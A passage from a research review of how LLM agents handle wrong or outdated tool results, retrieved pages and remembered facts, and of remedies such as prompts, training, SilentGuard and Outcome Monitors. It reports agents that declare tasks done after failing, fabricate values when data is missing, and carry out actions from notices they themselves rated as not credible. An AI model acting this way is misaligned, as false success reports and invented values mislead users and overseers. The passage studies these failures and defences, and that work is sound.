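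Another experiment shows why a test needs both accurate and inaccurate claims. It used 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, so the right verdict was always "inaccurate". Qwen3-8B endorsed only 1 of 50 without any evidence but 16 of 49 when it could search. It probably didn't know more without search, since a model that rejects every claim would get a perfect score on this test.

Search results can also contradict each other. For the athletes, 72% of the sets of results showed the current club in at least one preview, and 70% showed the old one. When Gemma 4 31B had to search, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, the model endorsed none.

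A newer page isn't always an update. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a page about the United States for a question about the whole world. If that page is newer, a model may wrongly discard the correct worldwide figure as outdated. This resembles a source change, because the page's figure is accurate but has a different scope.

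Even a current page in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Walters and colleagues also wrote prompts that listed an athlete's old club as a known fact and then added the current page. The model gpt-oss-20b still named the old club in 34 of 57 cases. Measurements inside the model showed that the page had raised the new club's score but not lowered the old one's enough. Varlamov and colleagues found the opposite error in two of four model families, where the model repeated a wrong tool result even though the correct remembered answer still ranked high internally.

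### Accepting false news and using true news

Walters and colleagues didn't plant false updates, so they couldn't measure how often a model would accept one. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 3,629 questions about news events with a true passage and a false one. A language model wrote both passages in the same news style. About half of the events happened before the tested models' training data ended, and half happened after.

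The table shows how often models gave the planted answer after a false passage and the correct answer after a true one. The prompt let them use both the passage and their own knowledge.

| Model | False passage, older events | False passage, newer events | True passage, older events | True passage, newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
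| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | not tested | 71.6% |

o4-mini and GPT-5.1 could use what they remembered to reject false passages about older events. They accepted fewer than half of these and still used most of the true ones. For newer events, this advantage almost disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted true and false passages equally often, and only o4-mini accepted true ones more often than false ones. The false passages read like news, and the models remembered so little about the newer events that they had to judge passages mostly by how they read.

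Telling a model to check a passage can make it decline to answer when the passage is true and accept the passage when it is false. Lai and Huang told models to judge whether a passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline to answer. On older events, this instruction reduced the share of questions GPT-5.1 answered correctly after a true passage from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined more often. It also accepted more false passages, up from 42.7% to 74.8%, probably because the prompt gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge.

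None of these six models is among the strongest available in late 2026. The passages also describe new events, which don't always replace an older fact in the model's memory. *FutureBench* measures both mistakes on invented passages, while *Retrieved but Not Read* measures responses to real changes without planted errors. A test that combined the two would come closer to the inventory agent's problem.

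### Acting on notices the model distrusts

A model can correctly judge that information is unreliable and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organizations. Some asked for passwords or payments, and others announced changes to schedules, places or procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to do what the notice said, using simulated tools.

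Even when models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they often carried out the harmful action. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of these cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 63%, Gemma 2 27B in 67%, Gemma 2 9B in 73% and Qwen3-14B in 99%. These rates may understate the problem, because rating the notice reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

If the threshold for acting depends on how much harm a mistake could do, it can be sensible to act on a doubtful notice when the worst result is a wrong time in a calendar. Gemini 3.6 Flash behaved somewhat like this. It refused every false request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and similar matters, although it rated those notices only 1.7 on average.

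Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level when users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without directly requesting the action. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less willing to act in general. By contrast, adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average credibility rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

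Kanaan and colleagues didn't record whether a model warned the user while it acted. A warning might let the user correct a calendar entry, but it could come too late for a payment.

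## Whether agents notice that their experience is out of date

What an agent learns while working can go out of date, as can facts it learned in training. The agent may rely on earlier tool calls in the conversation, notes it has saved or scripts it has written. If a tool then changes permanently, a surprising result can be correct even though it contradicts the agent's experience, which is now wrong.

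Suppose the inventory agent has noted that the tool counts all ten sites, and the company then permanently switches the tool to counting only one. Unless the agent corrects its note, it will misread the count every morning. It might trust the note and never check the tool's description. It might check, see "one site", and dismiss it as a typo. Or it might understand that the tool has changed but still treat a count of 50 as the company's total. All three failures lead to the same wrong order, but they need different remedies.

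### Experienced agents and novices

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had used a tool before with agents that hadn't. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. If the agent uses the wrong name, the calendar confirms the request but stores the event without participants. Real software has similar inconsistencies. In Todoist, a task manager, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

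The experiment has three steps:

1. An agent completes a task on one version, such as scheduling a meeting. The researchers keep the attempt only if the stored result is right.
2. The agent receives a similar task in the same conversation. The service either stays the same, so the agent's experience is valid, or silently switches to the other version, so its experience is outdated.
3. Novice agents receive only the later task.

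Each version is the old one in some runs and the new one in others, so the two experienced groups differ only in whether their experience matches the current version. To measure checking, the researchers logged whether an agent searched the documentation before it first changed any data, and whether it read the stored record afterwards.

The table shows the share of tasks that six models completed, and how often they searched the documentation first.

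| Where the agent could learn the current rule | Novices succeeded | Valid experience | Outdated experience | Novices searched first | Outdated experience, searched first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value, documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
| New field or value, also in the tool's schema | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| New meaning of a number, documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
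| New meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |

Agents with outdated experience did worse than novices in every row, even when the schema they were shown listed the new field. With complete documentation, 347 of their 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done.

Most of these failures happened because the agent didn't check the stored record. In 184 of 350 runs with complete documentation and a detailed schema, the agent used the old form and never read the record, and 183 of those runs failed. In another 97 runs, the agent used the old form but then read the record, and it corrected the mistake in 94 of them. Qwen3.8-Flash read the record after every write and completed all its tasks in this setting, while MiniMax-M3 never read it and completed 5%.

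The agents also wrote about valid and outdated experience in much the same way. About a quarter of the runs in each group referred to the earlier task before the first write. Only 9% of the runs with outdated experience mentioned a plan to check the documentation, compared with 69% of novice runs. (These figures come from a search for key phrases, so they are approximate.)

In at least one run, the agent noticed the change and carried on regardless. GLM-5.3-Flash saw that the schema no longer listed a field and wrote: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In another condition, the service returned the stored record after every write. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the returned record showed the error, but the agent didn't try again. The logs can't show whether those agents noticed the error and ignored it or didn't read the record closely.

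### When experience is still worth using

It would be a mistake to conclude that agents should ignore their experience. Every agent in the outdated group had experience that was wrong on exactly the detail the task required, which is the worst case. When the meaning of a number isn't documented, let $q$ be the chance that it has changed since the agent last used it. An agent that relies on its experience succeeds with probability

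$$1.00\,(1-q) + 0.23\,q = 1 - 0.77\,q$$

This beats the novices' 63% as long as $q$ is below about 48%. In the eleven-week study by Chen and colleagues, only 7 of 59 tools changed their responses, so an agent would usually do better with its notes than without them. With complete documentation, however, novices already succeed on most or all tasks, so experience mainly saves effort. An agent that never checks whether its notes are still accurate then takes a risk for a small gain.

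Repetition made agents more careless. With outdated experience, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, and the share of agents that began by searching the documentation fell from 4% to zero. Xu and colleagues also moved the experience out of the conversation and gave agents tasks they could hardly complete without it. Outdated experience then reduced success by 27 percentage points when the agent kept it in a memory file, 20 when the harness retrieved the most relevant notes, and 30 when the agent had saved a script. The reduction was 53 points when the earlier task remained in the conversation.

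Agents may check more when they have more actions available for checking. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing an outdated constraint. Agents that could use only two of their six actions for verification rarely checked the original record. When they could use four, they checked it in 88.7% of cases.

The result also depends on how researchers create an agent's experience. When Xu and colleagues scripted the earlier task and included a step that read the record back, agents copied that step and succeeded in 88% of the tasks after a change, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Studies that script an agent's past may therefore make agents look more careful than they are.

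### Commands that run but mislead

An agent can also have outdated habits even without notes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They had GPT-5.5 solve a task and then identify what its solution assumed, such as that it could write to a certain folder. They then changed the computer so that the assumption was no longer true, and kept the new task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one worked. The agent's instructions stayed the same and didn't mention the change.

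Seven models attempted both versions of each task five times. On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On the other two it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

Many of the changes produced an error immediately. In other cases, a command ran normally and the problem appeared only in its output or at a later step. The next table describes five of these cases, each with a run that failed.

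| Change | What the agent got | What the failed run did |
|---|---|---|
| Log files use a different text encoding | A search for error messages finds none | GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious, repeated similar searches and concluded that the logs contained no such messages |
| A data file repeats its header line | A script writes four files instead of three | GPT-OSS-120B blamed a blank line, tried to delete the wrong file and stopped with four |
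| A setting adds a folder name to archived files | The archive contains `raw/error.log` instead of `error.log` | GPT-5.4-mini saw the wrong names and repeated the same command |
| Git, a version-control program, reuses an old decision | Git reports a merge error but marks the conflict as resolved, with the old text | Kimi-2.6 saw that the text was old and saved it anyway |
| A hidden setting overrides the database address | The program builds normally but can't start | GPT-5.5 never tried to start it |

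All three failures appear here. GPT-5.5 didn't check whether its program would start, and it explained away the zeros in the log search. GPT-OSS-120B also came up with a wrong explanation for what it saw. In the runs with the archive and the old text, the agents recognized that the output was wrong but carried on.

A model's general ability doesn't determine whether it succeeds in such a case. In the log task, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded where this run of GPT-5.5 failed, because it examined the raw bytes of a file and recognized the encoding. In another run of the Git task, Kimi-2.6 found that the requested update was missing and restored it from the project's history. These selected examples don't show how often each failure occurs. The overall success rates don't show this either, because they combine such cases with changes that produce an immediate error.

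### Recognizing a change and finding its cause

Singh and colleagues measured where agents got stuck by having GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' runs. An agent "recognized" a change when it treated the evidence as unexpected, "diagnosed" it when it identified what had changed, and "revised" its strategy when a new approach got past the obstacle.

| Model | Recognized | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
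| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

The two models recognized changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to find the cause. This is some of the best evidence that noticing a change and finding its cause are separate skills. A test that measured only noticing would have rated the two models about the same.

For every model, runs that changed strategy after a correct diagnosis succeeded more often than runs that changed strategy without one. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 96% and 68%, and for Mistral Large 3 they were 57% and 16%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to work around.

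When the researchers used the task instructions to tell models about the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. The remaining loss must come from something other than failing to discover the change, such as difficulty finding a method that works under the new conditions.

### Outdated memories of a user

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize that a remembered fact no longer holds. Its 400 scenarios concern facts about a user rather than tools. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they broke a leg playing basketball. The later message never mentions cycling, so the model has to work out the consequence. The two messages can be far apart in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens.

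Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes that they do and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last just asks for a commuting plan for the week. The best existing model or memory system tested answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly.

The researchers conclude that systems often find the newer information but fail to act on it. But the model answers each question separately, and only the direct question prompts it to look for a change. If it suggests a bicycle route, it may have ignored the injury or never connected it with the request.

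### Tools that stop working

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names such as `fn_x9`, so the agents had to learn what each one did by trying it. In one condition, some tools exchanged names between the five tasks of an episode. An agent could use what it already knew to find them again. For example, if the name that used to read files now listed folders, the agent could next try the name that used to list folders. Instead, agents either kept testing names that had already failed or searched through all the tools.

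The study's main figure, a fall in completed episodes from 93% to 3%, is much larger than the effect of outdated beliefs alone. The 93% comes from tools with ordinary names, while the 3% comes from combining scrambled names, name changes, random timeouts and time limits. Scrambling the names alone reduced completion to 32%, and adding name changes without the timeouts or time limits reduced it to 23%.

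Nine of the 15 models completed at most 10% of scrambled episodes before any names changed, so name changes could barely lower their scores. The average for the other six fell from 77% to 57% with name changes. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in both conditions, so not every model keeps using old names.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent has to schedule meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which works at any time. Calls to the other groups return a failure message. The working group changes at fixed points without an announcement. As a control, Ye also continued a copy of each saved session in which the working group stayed the same.

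The main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group in the period after each change point, so a score of 1 would mean the agent never called another group in those periods. The four models scored between 0.13 and 0.38. The table gives the share of calls to the working group after the second change point, which is easier to interpret.

| Model | No change | Change to the group that worked first | Change to a group that had never worked |
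|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% |

In the control, where nothing changed, MiMo-V2.5 made only 40% of its calls to the working group. This suggests that it had never fully stopped calling the first group, and that it seemed to adapt very well when that group started working again only because its old habit happened to become correct again.

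GPT-5.5's low shares are also less serious than they look, because it often called several groups at once. When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still called it and completed the task in 87% of turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 39%. Trying several tools at once protects against a change, but it uses more calls and would be dangerous if every tool could place an order.

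### Which failures each study can detect

Whether a study can distinguish the three failures depends on what it records.

| Study | What is out of date | Not checking | Explaining the evidence away | Seeing the change but carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The agent's earlier calls and notes | Yes, from its searches and reading of records | Only in individual transcripts | Partly, when it receives a wrong record and leaves it |
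| Singh and colleagues | Assumptions about how the computer works | Partly, when the agent never uncovers any evidence | Partly, when it recognizes a change but doesn't diagnose it | Partly, when it diagnoses a change but doesn't get past it |
| Chao and colleagues | Remembered facts about a user | No | No | Partly, when it recognizes a change only if asked |
| Toh and colleagues | What each tool name does | No | No | Partly, from repeated use of names that have failed |
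| Ye | Which tools work | No | No | Partly, from continued calls to failing tools |

"Partly" is ambiguous in important ways. An agent that recognizes a change but never diagnoses it may have settled on a wrong explanation, or it may have searched for the right one and not found it. An agent that diagnoses a change but doesn't overcome it may have tried a new approach that failed. Ye's agents can see that a call failed, but they may think the fault is temporary. How long they should keep trying depends on how often a working tool fails by chance, as in the puzzle world with the locked chest.

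### Lasting changes mixed with passing faults

The puzzle world mixes lasting changes with passing faults, but its models kept no notes. Among the newer tests, only *ScrambleToolBench* also mixes the two. Toh and colleagues say they want agents to tell them apart, but their combined condition tests this only weakly.

A temporary fault comes with a timeout message, so the agent can identify it without weighing any evidence. The combined condition has name changes, timeouts and time limits, and the main experiment has no condition with only name changes and timeouts. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with name changes alone or timeouts alone, 70% with time limits alone, and none with all three. It may have confused timeouts with name changes, or it may have run out of time while relearning the names.

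In the other tests, an agent that treated every failure as permanent would rarely pay for it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) even build this assumption into a score. Their OpenAgent tests change how tools behave, and the score for adapting is

$$e^{-(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts with the old method. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that tries the old method once more scores 0.37. This is reasonable in their test environment, which deliberately excludes the passing faults of real services. If faults could pass, the second attempt might be the right choice.

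A proper test would produce the same surprising result from a real change and from a malfunction. In the calendar, for example, an event could lack participants because the field was renamed `guests` or because the service lost the list once. The agent could tell which had happened by reading the schema, which would list `guests` only if the field had been renamed. It should then use the new field and correct its notes if there was a renaming, or repeat its old call and leave its notes alone if the loss was a one-time failure. A later task would show whether it had remembered the right lesson.

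## Prompts, training and outside checks that reduce the mistakes

A remedy has to make the agent accept fewer wrong tool results without making it reject more correct ones. An agent that rejected every result would never miss a fault, but it would be useless because it could not act on correct results either.

How much false rejection is tolerable depends on how common faults are. Let $w$ be the share of results that are wrong. Suppose a remedy lowers the share of wrong results the agent accepts by $g$, and raises the share of sound results it rejects by $h$. The remedy reduces the expected loss when

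$$w\,g\,C_{\text{missed}} > (1-w)\,h\,C_{\text{false}}$$

On an ordinary morning, the inventory agent has a 0.7% chance of a wrong result. If a missed fault costs $300 and a false alarm costs $600, a remedy helps only if $g$, the extra share of wrong results it catches, is more than about 284 times $h$, the extra share of sound results it rejects. A remedy that catches 50 more wrong results per 100 does net harm if it also rejects more than about 0.18 extra sound results per 100. After a reading of 50, the chance of a wrong result is 69.2%, and $g$ only has to exceed 0.89 times $h$. So a remedy that does harm as a daily routine can still be useful after a surprising reading.

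Varlamov and colleagues use a simpler test in MemToC. A remedy passes if the model keeps significantly more of its correct remembered answers when the tool is wrong, with no statistically significant drop in how often it follows a correct tool. A real drop may not be statistically significant in a small experiment, so passing this test doesn't prove that a remedy is harmless.

### Warnings in the prompt

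The simplest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. Sun and colleagues told models that the calculator could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. When the models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, and from 29% to 42% for Command-R. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which already scored 86% and 93%, gained two or three points. Without step-by-step reasoning, the warning didn't help Command-R.

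In the test where models accepted or rejected each output, the warning made the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, reject many correct outputs. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's overall score still rose from 79% to 86%, because half of the outputs in that test were wrong. The extra rejections would do far more harm with a calculator that is nearly always right. The larger models accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones at similar rates.

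By contrast, Kraishan's line asking agents to check each tool result made no difference to detection. Across the whole study, agents detected 58.8% of silent errors. The test of the line was limited because only Claude Haiku 4.5 received it, with and without extended thinking. All the agents also had an instruction to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may already have hinted that tools could fail.

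The warning may have worked for the calculator partly because judging one output on request is easier than noticing an anomaly in the middle of a task. The high accept-or-reject scores fit this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the warning also helped models that only had to solve the arithmetic problem.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides a more direct test. Agents counted catalogue records that met two or three conditions, while the catalogue service silently misapplied those conditions. A separate language model was used only to judge each result, and the harness blocked results it flagged as suspect. Agents still gave wrong counts in 70.8% of runs, compared with 74.0% with no check. When the judge also saw the answers to extra queries that exposed the contradiction, the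 rate fell to 6.1%.

So asking a model to judge a result helps little when the model has nothing to compare it with. This probably explains much of the difference between the two prompt experiments. A model can work out 9 × (20 + 7), but it often has no way to tell that an account balance is 30% too low. None of these studies tests the same error, with the same evidence, both when the model is asked to judge it and when the model encounters it during a task, so they can't show how much the longer task adds to the difficulty.

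An instruction to be honest has the same limitation. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the drop came from faults that produced an error message. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no indication that it is inventing anything.

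When a model does have something to compare, a prompt can make it too suspicious. In MemToC, a warning made Llama 3.1 8B keep its correct answer against a wrong tool 13 percentage points more often, but follow a correct tool 7 points less often. Asking it to assess which source was more likely right raised the first rate by 32 points and lowered the second by 9. When exactly one source is right, the warning increases correct choices only if the tool is right in fewer than 65% of conflicts, and the request to assess the sources does so only if the tool is right in fewer than 78%. A third prompt, which allowed the model to withhold an answer and report the conflict, cut its use of correct tool results from 88% to 24%.

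### Training

Varlamov and colleagues also tried two kinds of fine-tuning on four models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce a preferred answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred answer over a rejected one. Half of the training examples contained a wrong tool result, which the model had to replace with the correct answer, and half contained a correct result, which it had to follow. A model trained only on wrong results could learn to reject correct ones too. The researchers tested each model on questions they had kept out of its training.

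The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | +14.3 | No significant change | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | +5.8 | No significant drop | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | +17.0 | +5.6 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | +9.3 | No significant drop | Yes |
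| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | No gain | +5.9 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | No significant change | No significant change | No |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised | +41.8 | −27.6 | No |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 | No |

Both methods worked for the same two models, so the choice of model seems to matter more than the method. Supervised training gave Mistral by far the largest gain against wrong results, but mostly by making it distrust the tool in general, which shows why the test needs two parts. The trained version makes more correct choices than the original only if the tool is right in fewer than about 60% of conflicts.

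Even the successful models were still far from reliable. After supervised training, Llama kept its correct answer in 31.6% of cases when the tool was wrong, and Gemma did so in 26.9%. Only Gemma with supervised training passed the test under each of the three wordings of the instructions.

Most of the remedies also made models less willing to say that they couldn't answer when a tool returned an error message. Across prompts and training, 19 of 20 combinations of remedy and model reduced abstention after tool errors or on unanswerable questions. Supervised training cut Mistral's abstention rate after tool errors from 73.9% to 16.2%. Answering after an error can be right if the model knows the fact, but if it guesses, the remedy has replaced one kind of wrong answer with another.

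PALADIN, a method from 2025, trains agents to recover from failures. According to Kraishan, its developers inserted execution errors into records of agents using tools and trained agents on those records, which raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Panthi and Abdelfattah note that PALADIN also retrieves examples of successful recoveries while the agent works, so training may not account for all of the improvement. Because execution errors are visible to the agent, the result shows that agents can learn what to do after a visible failure but leaves open whether they can learn to notice a silent one.

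### How SilentGuard tests a result

Dip and colleagues moved the decision about a suspect result from the model to the harness. Their system, SilentGuard, looks for relations that must hold if a service answers its queries correctly.

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check and 30 failed (invented numbers). The agent asks how many tumour samples passed. If $A$ stands for "tumour", $B$ for "passed" and $N$ for the count that the service returns, then

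$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A)$$

A working service returns 90, 30 and 120 for the three queries, and the first two answers add up to the third. A service that ignores the quality condition returns 120 each time. The first 120 looks fine on its own, but the three answers can't all be correct, because 120 + 120 isn't 120.

SilentGuard applies this relation as follows:

1. The agent sends a query, and the harness runs it.
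2. The harness sends two more queries for each condition and tests the sums. A question with three conditions takes six extra queries.
3. If a sum is wrong, the harness repeats the original call once and releases the new result only if it passes.
4. If the result fails again, the harness removes the count. It tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
5. If the agent reports a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects it. After two rejections, the harness itself gives the answer "cannot be determined".

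When a tool returns a list, the harness can check that every record meets the query's conditions and that none appears twice. If a service publishes its parameters, the harness can reject a request that uses an unknown one. It can also rerun a query with a different value for one condition. If the number of results doesn't change, that suggests the service ignored the condition.

SilentGuard also uses rules learned from past results, but these can be wrong. If a rule held in all $n$ past examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$. It withholds a value that breaks the rule only if this rate is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples. No learned rule in the experiments had more than 52, so the harness warned about values that broke these rules but never withheld them.

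### From a warning to withholding

The main experiment used 36 counting tasks, six kinds of fault and seven open-weight models. Each fault affected every call, so repeating a call couldn't help.

| Set-up | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Prompt that urges caution and permits "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
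| Warning from the count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, with that prompt | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs where they received it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. The tasks asked for a count, which may have pushed agents to give a number they no longer trusted.

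Combining the warning with permission to answer "cannot be determined" removed some of that pressure and cut wrong answers to 18.2%. Permission alone had almost no effect, because the agents had no reason to use it. With both, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When SilentGuard withheld the value, no model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time.

Removing the failed count mattered. In a variant that left it visible but accepted only checked counts, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Some agents kept sending queries until a different query passed the check, then reported that query's count.

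GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna also fell for the faults, with 59.0% to 89.4% wrong answers when nothing protected them. SilentGuard cut this to between 0% and 1.4%. When the researchers instead told these models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. That fails the test for a remedy, because the models apparently declined to answer most sound questions too. (These runs took place on an internal platform at Genentech, a company with which all three researchers are affiliated, and its policy doesn't allow them to release the logs.)

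Training can also make a model act on the warning. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse after a warning about one kind of fault. On five other kinds, its rate of wrong answers fell from 73.3% to 6.7%. A version trained to repair the count instead still gave wrong answers in 45.3% of those cases. The version trained to refuse still relied on the harness to run the check.

### Abstaining and recovering

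SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by getting agents to decline to answer. When a fault was present, agents using it responded "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all tasks contained a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

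Another variant, automatic repair, recomputed a failed count by other methods and gave a correct answer in 57.3% of faulty runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. But the researchers had designed it with these faults in mind. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness without a model on 216 cases. Automatic repair returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, all from faults that satisfied the count relation.

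Whether withholding or repair is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a correct one does. Withholding is better when this ratio exceeds about 44 on the original faults and 0.8 on the new ones.

For transient faults, having the harness send every call twice and use the second result is simpler than SilentGuard and works better. On ToolMaze tasks in which only the first call to a tool failed silently, agents completed 60.4% with this method and 47.6% with SilentGuard. But the method also repeated bookings, payments and messages, on average 2.36 times per run.

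SilentGuard did help agents recover when it could point to a mistake in the request. Dip and colleagues found that 10 of 15 public research services ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, in one case 691 times too large. They gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine such services. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from comparing the request with the service's published parameters, a check that did as well on its own. It rejects the bad name with an error message, so the agent can usually find the right one and ask again.

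When the documentation instead gave a valid name but the wrong date format, the parameter check did not detect the error. The check that changes a condition's value cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, because the agents learned that the service had ignored the date but not which format it required.

### Outcome Monitors

Many tools don't allow an exact check. Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors, the automatic check in the earlier cost comparison, use learned rules instead. A program searches past results for properties that always held, such as a positive price, an order status from a short list, or a payment equal to the total of the items. When a new result breaks a rule, the agent still sees the value, with a warning that names the rule and lists other tools.

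On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 28.1% of runs with the warnings and 10.9% without. The warnings turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. In a simulated shop, the warnings raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks where an order had an impossible status, but completion stayed at 35 of 50 where a payment didn't match its items.

The list of tools was apparently the useful part of the warning. Agents given the warning without the list did no better than agents given no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Naming the broken rule made no measurable difference compared with a general caution, though the experiment could have missed an effect of less than about 18 points. So the agents may have succeeded by trying another tool, without working out what had gone wrong with the first.

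The rules caught 79.6% of faulty results and wrongly flagged 1.39% of sound ones. If only 0.7% of results were faulty, about 29% of the warnings would be correct.

These rates depend on how well the faults match the rules. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the rules, detection fell to about 46%. With one model, the monitor caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 errors in plausible text. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, it missed nearly all the faults because a wrong count is still a positive number. It gave warnings in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of sound ones.

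### Checking the answer against the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues' verification-first monitor inspects the agent's answer as well as its steps. Once a visible error has occurred, a second, stronger language model watches the agent and can tell it to change course. Before the agent submits an answer, the monitor checks four things:

1. Code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool result.
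2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows the agent received. This happens before the monitor rejects a value for not appearing in a result, so that a correct total isn't mistaken for an invention.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

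If the answer fails, the agent can revise it once, which limits the harm from a mistaken veto. An early version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The researchers give no such count for the final version, but they report that its recalculation step still rejected some correct answers.

Overall, the monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points even though its fabrication fell by 6.9.

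With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs because it detected no error. A code-only version left fabrication at 40.7%, no better than with no monitor, because a wrong total still matches the incomplete rows.

### What each remedy does with a real change

A remedy can block a wrong value without finding its cause, and it may also block a true value that breaks an expected pattern. Most of these studies compare faulty results with correct, unsurprising ones, so they hardly test whether a remedy blocks true but unexpected values. MemToC comes closest, because some of its correct tool results contradict the model's memory. The last column of the table is therefore mostly inferred from how each remedy works.

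| Remedy | What it reveals about the cause | Likely response to a true but surprising result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Nothing | The model may reject it more often |
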